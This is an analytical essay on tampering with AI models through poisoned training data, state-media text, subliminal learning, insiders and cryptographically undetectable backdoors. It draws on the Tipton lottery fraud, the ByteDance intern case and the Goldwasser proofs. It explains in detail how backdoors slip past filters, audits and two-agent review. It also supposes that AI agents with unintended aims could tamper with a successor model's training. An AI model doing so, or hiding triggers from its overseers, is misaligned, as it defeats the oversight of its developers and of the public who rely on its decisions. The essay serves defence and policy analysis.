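These studies mostly measure live search, so they can't show whether Pravda's content has affected any model's weights. DFRLab instead searched Common Crawl, a source of training data, and found 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It says such a concentration will "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

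Its own tests give reason for doubt. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times in 2023. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation's site, "Reliable Russian News", although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have seen them too rarely to memorise them. The researchers could not run the test on Pravda itself because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

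### State media in training data

State media that publish openly probably influence models more than covert networks do, because they have produced far more text over a longer period. The best evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). The paper concentrates on China, where the researchers could trace particular articles to the government.

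Researchers started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They searched for five-word sequences shared with the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training data. They counted a match only when the overlap was large enough that human readers would generally suspect copying.

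About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the copied text.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorized. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

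To test whether such text changes a model's opinions, the researchers gave Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), extra training on different sets of Chinese documents. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained further on 6,400 scripted articles answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did. Other state-controlled news on the same events had a weaker effect, and random Chinese web pages had the weakest.

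When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 random pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

Waight and colleagues then compared answers across languages, on the theory that a question in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese training text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing.

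The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. The researchers first tested models from 2023 and 2024, then repeated three of the six studies on the newest models available at publication and got the same results.

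Part of the gap between languages may have other causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, or may avoid criticising it. Countries with a censored press also differ from those with a free press in many other ways. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their studies has possible innocent explanations, and base their argument on the combined evidence. That evidence is convincing that scripted text is in the data and that it can shift a model, but how much of the gap in commercial models the text accounts for remains uncertain.

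They also think the influence has so far been unintentional. Chinese officials wrote for newspaper readers, and developers collected the text because it was free and plentiful. A builder can therefore truthfully say that nobody tried to bias its model, even when the model favours a government.

Smaller languages are more exposed. Li and colleagues found that state media make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English web pages in FineWeb's crawls, but 7.8% of those in Belarusian and 17.8% of those in Uyghur. Norwegian Nynorsk has a similar share to Belarusian, but all of it comes from editorially independent broadcasters. In Uyghur, about 59% of the state media pages, or roughly a tenth of all Uyghur pages, come from outlets whose content a government controls.

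None of this research tested decisions such as scoring a state-owned company's bid. A ministry could test this fairly easily by submitting the same bid in two languages and comparing the scores. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider ideological bias the least worrying kind of tampering because standard tests can detect it. That seems right as long as somebody runs the tests in the language the officials use.

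### Why 250 documents can be enough

Scripted news shifts a model's opinions for everyone who asks. A backdoor stays hidden until a trigger appears, and planting one can take surprisingly little text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

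Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The rest, which came only in the two smallest sizes, received half or twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These documents taught the model to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

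The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The table shows what share of each model's training text those 250 documents made up, and how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had required the same share as on the smallest model. The last row is for a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb's English collection.

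| Model's parameters | Tokens of training text | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| Hypothetical | 15 trillion | 0.000003% | about 310,000 |

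If an attacker had to poison a certain share of the training data, poisoning the hypothetical model would take an operation on the scale of the Pravda network. But if about 250 pages are enough however large the training set is, one person with a website could write them in a few weeks. Adding clean data would then not protect the developer, and it would make the poisoned pages harder to find.

The last row goes well beyond the experiment, though. Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting that a small number of documents can poison models "of any size", but Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. DFRLab's test model was about 30 times larger. Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training data, while an attacker would have to get pages past a real developer's filters.

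The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after a particular phrase, was also easy to learn and would be useless for rigging a tender. Souly and colleagues also tested switching from English to German and, in fine-tuning, obeying harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. In both cases, as before, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The fine-tuning result is relevant to public bodies because developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. But a bidder would want something subtler, such as a small preference for one firm that affects only close contests, and these experiments don't show how many documents that would take.

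The *Nature* paper gives a rough idea of how much text a subtler aim might require. The 6,400 scripted articles that made Llama 2 friendlier to China's government are about 26 times the 250 that planted a backdoor in a model of the same size. The comparison is loose. Waight and colleagues first measured the effect at 6,400 articles, so fewer might have been enough. They also added the articles after the main training rather than during it, and used a model that had seen little Chinese, which probably made it easier to sway.

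Backdoors from public text may already have appeared outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that later let users bypass the safety rules of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence is largely Pliny's own account.

A planted behaviour may also fade with further training, although DFRLab says that the only cure for a poisoned model is to retrain it completely. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at different speeds depending on how they had planted it. Developers could not rely on this, but the training they do anyway may give them some protection.

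### Text that looks harmless

A developer who had people or software read all the training data would catch planted gibberish and probably crude propaganda. This check would fail, though, if a model could pick up a preference from text that never mentions it.

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output doesn't mention that trait, and called this subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, so a person reading the training data would have seen nothing about cats. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and gave answers like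 "Purrfect!"

For example, a contractor could tell a copy of a ministry's model to favour one construction firm, then have it write thousands of innocent-looking exercises for fine-tuning. The ministry's staff could read every exercise and find no mention of the firm. It is unknown whether this would work, because a bias in scoring bids is a much more complex trait than a fondness for cats.

Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so an outsider's model could not pass its preferences to every other model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by adjusting all the weights, and pre-training would be largely safe from it. But Cloud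 and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains those results.

### What curators can do, and what they can leave out

The people who assemble training data have four main defences against planted text.

| Defence | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
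|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, which list where each document came from and when | Documents from a source that later proves hostile, which the developer can find and remove | Copies of the same text on unrelated sites |
| Limits on how much text one source can supply | Floods of articles from a single publisher | 250 documents, or a network that spreads its output over 150 sites |
| Filters that remove suspicious or poor text | Gibberish, spam and known propaganda | Well-written falsehoods and number sequences that carry a hidden trait |
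| Comparison models, trained with and without a suspect source | A general shift in opinions | A backdoor whose trigger the tester does not know |

Provenance records help most after someone has discovered planted text. A developer that learns of a new propaganda network can look up which models trained on the network's pages. Outsiders have to trust the developer's records unless the developer can prove what it trained on, and cryptographers are working on ways to do that. Records also offer little protection against employees who can alter the data themselves.

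Comparison models are the most direct test because they measure how a source affects a model instead of how the source looks. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 was in effect this kind of test. Training a large model twice would be very expensive, but if 250 documents affect a small model about as much as a large one, a developer could test a suspicious batch on a small model first. To detect hidden traits, though, the test model would need to come from the same base model as the real one.

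Blocking sites is simpler but may accomplish less than it appears to. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from live search. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the contested claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34, though the test was too small to detect a modest effect. Other sites may have carried the same stories. NewsGuard warned of this in 2025, because Pravda mostly copies its material and keeps adding new domains.

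Each of these defences requires someone to decide which sources are suspect, and that decision can bias a model as effectively as planted text can. For example, the database that Li and colleagues used classed Voice of America and its sister broadcasters, which the US government funds, as editorially independent until 2024 and as state-controlled in 2025. A developer that excluded every state-controlled outlet would have dropped about 9 million of their English pages because of that change. The same rule would exclude both Al Jazeera and RT.

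Governments make some of these decisions too. The European Union blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, but most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian outlets. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (The Insider, 2026) attributes this finding to the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. Enforcing the ban in chatbots would keep out much propaganda. It would also set a precedent for governments to tell developers which news their models can use, and some governments would use it against their critics.

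Letting publishers decide whether to allow crawlers also affects which public media end up in training data. Li and colleagues found that among English-language state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures slightly exaggerate the rise because they label outlets by their 2025 status, but with labels from 2022 the share still rises from 33% to 82%. The sharp increase after mid-2024 came mainly from independent broadcasters that disallowed crawlers, while most controlled outlets continued to allow them. The broadcasters were entitled to protect their work, but a developer that respects their wishes and changes nothing else will train its next model on a selection of public media with a larger share from government-controlled outlets.

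Balancing the sources does not guarantee accuracy either. Li and colleagues asked four older models, including GPT-4o, which country various disputed territories belonged to, after letting them consult state media. When the models could draw on media from every country that claimed a territory, their answers varied less between languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact.

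A curator could help a construction firm without planting any text, by removing the local newspapers that had reported on its collapsed bridge. The curator could justify the removal by saying that the newspapers' websites were badly formatted. An auditor who read all the remaining text would find no trace of the favour, and would need a list of the sources the curator had removed, with the reason for each, to detect it.

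## Insiders who tamper with the systems they build

A developer's employees can tamper with a system through the access their jobs give them, without planting web pages for a crawler to find. The most complete public record of an employee rigging a supposedly impartial machine comes from American lotteries and involves no AI. Eddie Tipton was information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for state lotteries. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to a scheme in which he had programmed lottery computers to produce numbers he could predict.

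### A machine that cheated on three days a year

Some lotteries draw numbered balls from a drum, while others use a computer called a random number generator. Tipton wrote the software for the association's generators, which 37 states and US territories used, according to Fortune (2015). The magazine Artful Living reports that he also handled the association's network security and reviewed the security of lottery games in nearly three dozen states, so players were relying on the person who wrote the software to protect it and help inspect it too.

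The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) explains how the fraud worked. One file on Wisconsin's three machines contained extra code that took over on the 147th, 327th and 363rd days of the year, if that day was a Wednesday or Saturday and the draw was after 8 p.m. In non-leap years those days are 27 May, 23 November and 29 December. The code then calculated the winning numbers from facts Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game. At all other times the machine picked numbers at random.

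In December 2007 Tipton gave his friend Robert Rhodes index cards covered in numbers and told him to play all of them in Wisconsin's Megabucks draw on 29 December. Rhodes won, received $783,257.72 after tax and gave Tipton his share in cash. They tried again three years later, but Rhodes had second thoughts and played only some of the numbers, leaving out the winning set.

The association normally sent its code to outsiders to verify before a lottery used it. Investigators found that the file on Wisconsin's machines was not the one the association had submitted. Iowa's investigators said Tipton added his code after a security firm's audit, according to ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*. Rhodes gave a more detailed account, which he said came from Tipton. In this version, Tipton built the software on camera while an auditor watched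 online, and slipped in his own file with the same size and checksum as the legitimate one.

A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents. Simple checksums are meant to catch copying errors, and someone who knows the formula can adjust a file until its number matches. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern cryptographic hash, which serves the same purpose. Rhodes may have misremembered the details, but on either account the auditors approved one file and the lottery ran another.

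Testing the altered machine on an ordinary day would not have exposed the tampering. If Megabucks kept to its Wednesday and Saturday schedule, it held 314 draws from 29 December 2007 to 29 December 2010, and only four met Tipton's conditions. An auditor who watched 50 of the 314, chosen at random, would have had about an even chance of missing all four. Seeing a rigged draw would not have revealed much either, because 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49 look as random as any other six numbers.

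A better test would have set the machine's clock to each future draw date and run every draw twice. An untampered generator has about a 1 in 14 million chance of picking the same six numbers out of 49 twice in a row. But when the forensic consultant Herb Delahanty ran the altered code under the recreated conditions of the four draws, he got exactly the numbers that the lottery had drawn. To try this test, however, an auditor would have had to suspect that the date mattered. Tipton could also have chosen a trigger that is harder to test exhaustively, such as an unusual sequence of keystrokes by the operator.

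In *Hacking Lottery Machines*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) pointed out that the numbers became predictable only after the audit. He thought the case should worry anyone who favours electronic voting.

### How investigators caught Tipton

On 23 December 2010, Tipton bought an Iowa lottery ticket, although his job barred him from playing. Six days later it won a $16.5 million jackpot. For almost a year nobody credibly claimed the prize, and then lawyers tried to collect it for a company in Belize without saying who had bought the ticket. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay and asked for an investigation. The investigation made little progress until October 2014, when the state released a petrol station's video of the buyer.

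A hood hid the man's face, but several people recognised his voice. One worked for the Maine Lottery and remembered Tipton from a week-long security audit he had done there. Jason Maher, a colleague who hoped to clear him, compared the recording with one of Tipton from Maher's home security cameras and found that the voices matched.

A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015, before anyone had found his code. Prosecutors argued that he had used a thumb drive to install a self-deleting program in the draw room, which people could enter only in pairs and on camera. His lawyer called this the "Mission: Impossible" theory. The file found later suggests that he needed no such visit, because he could have rigged the software before it arrived, and the rules for entering the room would not have prevented that.

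Investigators then compared about 45,000 winning tickets from around the country with Tipton's phone records and Facebook friends. Sophos (2016) reports that they linked him to six prizes, all from draws on 23 November or 29 December between 2005 and 2011. The prosecutor Rob Sand says in A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022) that Wisconsin still had a machine from that period with its software intact, while every other one investigators located had been wiped. He says the tickets had a face value of more than $20 million and that $2 million to $3 million was paid out.

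Iowa's Supreme Court overturned Tipton's original conviction in June 2017 because prosecutors had brought a charge too late. By then he had signed a plea agreement covering several states, according to Associated Press' *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed* (2017). He received a sentence of up to 25 years and left prison on parole in 2022. In 2020 he sued Iowa, saying it had pressured him into admitting crimes he did not commit, but his complaint does not account for a file that reproduces four past draws.

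The investigation depended on somebody having to collect the prize. A company that wins a rigged tender looks like any other winner and has no need to hide behind a trust in Belize. Investigators also needed an old machine that nobody had erased. If a developer deleted old versions of a model, its instructions and its training data, investigators would have much less to examine.

### Spoiling a model and steering it

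The best-known accusation of insider tampering at an AI developer concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed him that August for deliberately interfering with model training in a research project. It said he had altered code because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. In November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

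Both the culprit and the damage are in dispute. According to ByteDance, the former intern denied responsibility and blamed another intern. Posts on Chinese social media claimed the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said these figures were seriously exaggerated and that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. The company had a reason to play down the damage when addressing its customers, although plaintiffs usually have an incentive to emphasize the damage they claim.

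Banerjee and Aarne separate "model sabotage", which makes a model worse, from "model subversion", which makes it serve the attacker. ByteDance accused its intern of sabotage. Developers have a good chance of noticing sabotage because they regularly save copies of a model during training and record how many errors it makes, so sudden damage stands out. But a subverted model can score as well as before on every ordinary test. The ByteDance case is evidence that a junior employee could disrupt a training run, but we can infer little from it about whether he could have given the model a lasting preference without anyone noticing.

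The closest public example of an insider steering a commercial model is the unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, which did not change the model's training. Other reported cases involve theft, such as xAI's August 2025 lawsuit against a former engineer for allegedly stealing trade secrets. Theft leaves the original model unchanged, so the people who rely on its decisions are no worse off.

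### Who can change a model from inside

Several groups inside a laboratory can change a model, often without knowing much about one another's work. Some control its reward signals, the scores its answers receive during part of training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so whoever decides which answers score highly shapes the model's behaviour. The table shows how each group could help a construction firm win public tenders.

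| Who | What they can change | How they could favour the firm | Where evidence might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data staff and contractors | Documents and example answers | Add examples in which the firm's bids get high marks | Earlier copies of the data and records of edits |
| Engineers who run training | Code that selects, orders and weights the data | Make the model see those examples many times | Code history and records of the run |
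| Designers of reward signals | Scoring programs and instructions to human raters | Give extra points for praising the firm's methods | Old versions of the scoring program |
| Staff who release models | The final weights and the prompt | Replace the approved model with another | A comparison of the approved and running files |
| Executives | Any of these, through other people | Order a change and call it a product decision | Messages and approvals, if anyone keeps them |

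Insiders can also avoid defences that would stop an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an outsider would have to publish about 250,000 of them for 250 to get through. An employee who can add text after the filter has run needs only 250. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies check their fine-tuning data less carefully than text from the open web, because most of it comes from private sources they trust.

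Reading the training data may not be enough to find tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model that screened the data failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In other experiments, models generalised from their training examples to a trigger and a harmful response, neither of which appeared in the data. By contrast, an investigator translated Tipton's code into 21 lines of plain language. A neural network contains no such lines, and detecting a planted aim in a finished model is much harder.

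Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to attempt such attacks and rate foreign governments as the greater threat. They leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats, arguing that stealing a model or extorting a ransom pays better than tampering with one. That argument is plausible for a general chatbot but seems too optimistic for a model that awards contracts, where one changed decision can be worth millions. Tipton earned just under $100,000 a year and had access to machines used to award jackpots worth millions.

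### Why senior staff are the hard case

Chief executives and technical directors can grant themselves exceptions. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review their conduct. An engineer on duty might ask a colleague to explain a midnight request for the fine-tuning data for a ministry's model, but would probably send the file to the chief technology officer without asking why.

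Such leaders may also not need to break any rule. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted, the reverse of how Tipton's code worked. Tipton had to hide his file from his employer, but Volkswagen's engineers built their software as part of the product.

The law is clearer about employees who act without permission. Wisconsin charged Tipton with altering computer data "without authorization". In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act covers insiders who work for a foreign government. However, Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main computer crime law applies to employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. An executive could argue that a change he ordered was authorised by definition.

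A control that protects the public from executives therefore has to involve somebody they cannot dismiss or overrule, such as an outside assessor or the customer. For example, a ministry could require that its own staff approve each new version of its model before it goes into use.

### What each control prevents

Most of the usual controls against insiders come from banking and computer security, and each deals with a different weakness.

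| Control | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separated duties | One person builds, checks and releases the system | The people involved report to the same boss |
| Two-person approval | One person makes a change alone | The second person approves without looking, or is a friend |
| Logs that nobody can edit | Someone changes the system and deletes the evidence | Nobody reads them, or they leave out the important step |
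| Signed data and code | Someone swaps a file after its approval | The approved file was already bad |
| Staff vetting | The company hires someone with a known motive to cheat | The motive appears later |
| Whistleblower channels | Managers suppress what employees know | Employees fear retaliation or have noticed nothing |

Separating duties would have made Tipton's fraud much harder. After the scandal broke, the head of the Iowa Lottery said that the association had divided responsibilities further and brought in new equipment and cameras. A second approver would have helped less if the association had picked the obvious candidate, its chief security officer, Ed Stefan. He had known Tipton since university, helped him get the job and bought land with him. Stefan was horrified when he recognised his friend in the video, and the published accounts do not suggest that he took part. But he trusted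 Tipton so much that he probably would not have read his code line by line.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers require several people to approve any change to training data and any model release, and have someone independent confirm that the released model matches the approved one. They want logs and datasets kept on write-once, read-many storage so that even an administrator cannot secretly change them. Developers should also record every filter and alteration they apply to the data. They can test the filters by planting samples that a working filter must catch. If these get through, somebody may have weakened the filter.

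A signature here is a code that shows who approved a file and reveals any later change. Comparing the file in use with the signed one would have exposed Tipton's swap. Such a comparison is much harder while a model is in training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving a copy after every step would help investigators, but 100,000 copies of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill 200,000 terabytes. Auditors could instead repeat part of the training and check that they get the same result, but results normally vary slightly even when nobody has interfered.

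Vetting and whistleblowing depend on people. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to run background checks on anyone who could read or alter the weights of an unreleased model. Such checks can reveal debts or a criminal record, but not whether an honest engineer will accept a bribe in three years.

People who knew Tipton provided the decisive leads in his case. After his conviction, a caller from Texas told the prosecutor that Tipton's brother had also won a lottery. Staff at an AI company might similarly know that a manager had asked for an odd change. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks. The law defines these using thresholds such as a billion dollars of damage, so a rigged tender would not qualify, though other laws might protect the person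 who reported it.

### What developers promise about insiders

Developers' security standards have focused on preventing the theft of a model's weights, and they have not covered some insiders. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised the standard it was about to apply to that model. The revision excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who already had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. It also excluded insiders recruited by a foreign state. Anthropic did adopt some controls on employees, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights.

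The exclusion was candid, and few companies could promise to withstand a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. But the excluded people are the ones best placed to tamper with a model. A standard for preventing theft also covers only part of what a bidder needs to know, which is who could have changed the weights and whether anyone would have noticed. It doesn't matter to the bidder whether a rival laboratory has a copy.

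### The cost of controls

Researchers object that controls like these slow them down. Banerjee and Aarne agree that many of the measures they recommend greatly reduce productivity, and they think this discourages companies from adopting them. They also propose dividing work on data filters so that no employee understands the whole system, but they warn that the filters may become worse and that the few people who still see everything gain more power.

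Developers can limit the extra work by applying the strictest controls to a few critical steps. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers who each start ten experiments a week. Giving every experiment a ten-minute review would take more than 800 hours a week, or the full-time work of about 20 people. If only 40 changes a week go into a model that the public will use, reviewing those would take less than seven hours. Most experiments never reach the public, so researchers could run them freely as long as nothing from an experiment enters a released model without a review.

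This is a good answer to the objection, but it makes the boundary between experiments and releases very important. A dataset assembled casually for a test can end up in a product a year later because it worked well. The lottery association also concentrated its checking on one critical step, outside verification, and Tipton still got his file into the machines. Reviewing only a few steps works if the developer can confirm that the public gets the version people approved.

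### AI agents as insiders

Traditional controls assume that insiders are people. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write much of the code at AI companies. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. An agent that can edit training code or generate training data has the kind of access that made Tipton dangerous, but a background check on an agent would make little sense.

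An agent can do harm because someone tells it to or because its own training went wrong. A dishonest employee could tell it to prepare a poisoned dataset, which would take less skill and time than doing the work by hand. Banerjee and Aarne also worried that agents with aims their developers never intended could pass those aims on by tampering with the next model's training. They doubted that the models they knew were capable enough to do this, but thought later ones might be.

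A hidden preference could also spread through subliminal learning, since developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to record which model produced each piece of text and to be especially careful with data from the model they are training.

AI agents weaken two-person approval. If an engineer has one agent write a change and another approve it, the records show two reviewers even though only one person knows what happened. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same problems or share a loyalty that an insider planted. Companies could require at least two people to approve critical changes, however many agents have reviewed them. They could also have a model from a different developer review the changes, since one dishonest insider is unlikely to have corrupted both models. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments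 buy models from several companies and use them to check one another's work.

Agents can also make dishonest insiders easier to catch. An engineer who asks an agent to favour a particular firm has to describe the plan in words, whereas one who edits a file alone may leave only the edit. If the company stores those instructions where the engineer cannot delete them, investigators can read them. An agent can also review every small change to the code, which few human reviewers have the patience to do. Both advantages disappear if an executive can switch off the logging or give instructions through a system that keeps no record.

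## A proof that a lending model can hide a backdoor

Controls on insiders work only if a careful enough inspection can find tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no inspection can find it, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The proof concerns classifiers, which are models that sort cases into groups, and the main example is a bank's lending model.

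A bank hires a firm, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model's inputs are the customer's name, age, income and address, and the amount requested. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications Snoogle has never seen. But Snoogle has built in a secret way to reverse any decision, and it sells a "profile-cleaning" service. A customer with poor prospects pays Snoogle, which tells him to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. He asks for 20,013 euros instead of 20,000, and the model approves the loan.

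### What "undetectable" means

The theorem compares two procedures for making a model from the same training data. The honest procedure produces an honest model, while the dishonest one produces an altered model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any application so that it gets the opposite decision from the altered model.

Suppose a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give the bank an honest model or an altered one, then asks the bank which it received. The bank would be right half the time by guessing. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test beats guessing by more than a negligible margin. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter, n, which is roughly the length of the key. An efficient test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, while a negligible margin shrinks faster than one over any fixed power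 of n. Snoogle can therefore make the backdoor harder to detect by choosing a longer key.

The theorem has a black-box version, in which the bank sees only the decisions, and a white-box version, in which it also sees the weights and the training data.

### Why outside tests fail

The black-box version covers any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer makes signatures with a secret key, and everyone else has a public key that can check a signature but cannot make one.

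Snoogle adds such a check to an ordinary lending model. The altered model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the decision Snoogle wants. If not, it gives the same decision as the ordinary model.

The two models therefore disagree only on applications that carry a valid signature. If the bank had a test that could tell the models apart by their decisions, at least one application in the test would have to carry a valid signature made without the secret key, so the bank would have found a way to forge signatures. If forgery is infeasible, no such test exists. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is about the weakest assumption cryptographers work with.

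Goldwasser and colleagues first explain the idea with a secret checksum instead of a signature. A given application has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching a 128-bit checksum, so a bank that tested a billion applications a second for a year would have about one chance in 10^22 of finding a match. But anyone who read the weights, or saw enough altered applications, could work out the checksum and stop paying Snoogle. With signatures, even a customer who has bought a hundred approvals can't alter another application himself to get it approved.

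The application must be long enough to hide a signature. A common kind of signature is 512 bits long, and the last two digits of a loan amount can hold fewer than seven bits, so the five-field form in the example is probably too short. Tender documents have much more room. A choice between two equivalent words, such as "start" and "begin", can carry one bit, so a 200-page bid could hide the signature with fewer than three such choices a page.

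An auditor who reads the weights could still catch Snoogle, because a lending model shouldn't contain a signature check. The auditor couldn't trigger the backdoor, but could tell the bank to reject the model.

### When the bank can see everything

The white-box version removes that protection, but only for much simpler models. The main example uses random Fourier features. The model multiplies the applicant's figures by random numbers, adds the products, and takes the cosine of the sum. It does this many times with different random numbers. Training sets the weight of each cosine, and the model approves the loan if the weighted sum is positive.

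Snoogle follows this procedure on the bank's data and rigs only the random numbers. It chooses them so that adding the secret key to an application shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every cosine changes sign. Their weighted sum therefore changes sign too, which turns a rejection into an approval whatever weights the training produced.

To catch this, the bank would have to notice that the random numbers are not really random. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) illustrate why this is difficult in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Unrigged numbers form a round cloud of points, while rigged ones form a stack of thin layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are obvious from the side, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the side in a space with hundreds of dimensions.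 They also built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests detected no difference between the backdoored models and clean ones.

The proof assumes that this problem, known as continuous learning with errors, is hard. An efficient solution would also let a quantum computer find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on such problems being hard.

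In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, but the attack exploits extra algebraic structure that the theorem does not rely on. A group of cryptographers wrote in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for lattices without this structure. If anything, the theorem's assumption looks safer than before.

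Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for another simple kind of neural network, with one hidden layer of random weights. Here they assume that nobody can efficiently find a group of people who all know each other when the group is hidden in a large random network of acquaintances.

The random-feature backdoor would be less profitable for Snoogle. The key is the difference between the original application and the altered one, so the first customer could subtract one from the other to find the key, then sell approvals himself. People may not even need the key, since Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without it can efficiently find changes that work better than Snoogle's. The same method must also work on an honestly trained model, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two models apart. The bank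 would therefore be vulnerable to such changes even if its supplier were honest.

### What follows for claims of impartiality

The black-box theorem means that passing any number of outside tests cannot by itself rule out favouritism by the builder. For every model that passes, the builder could have made an altered one that gives the same answers on those tests. If a ministry thinks there is a 5% chance that its supplier planted such a backdoor, a million clean tests should leave that estimate at 5%.

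Eddie Tipton's lottery code was also hard to find by testing, but an auditor could in principle have tried every date in the year, whereas there are too many possible signatures for any auditor to try them all.

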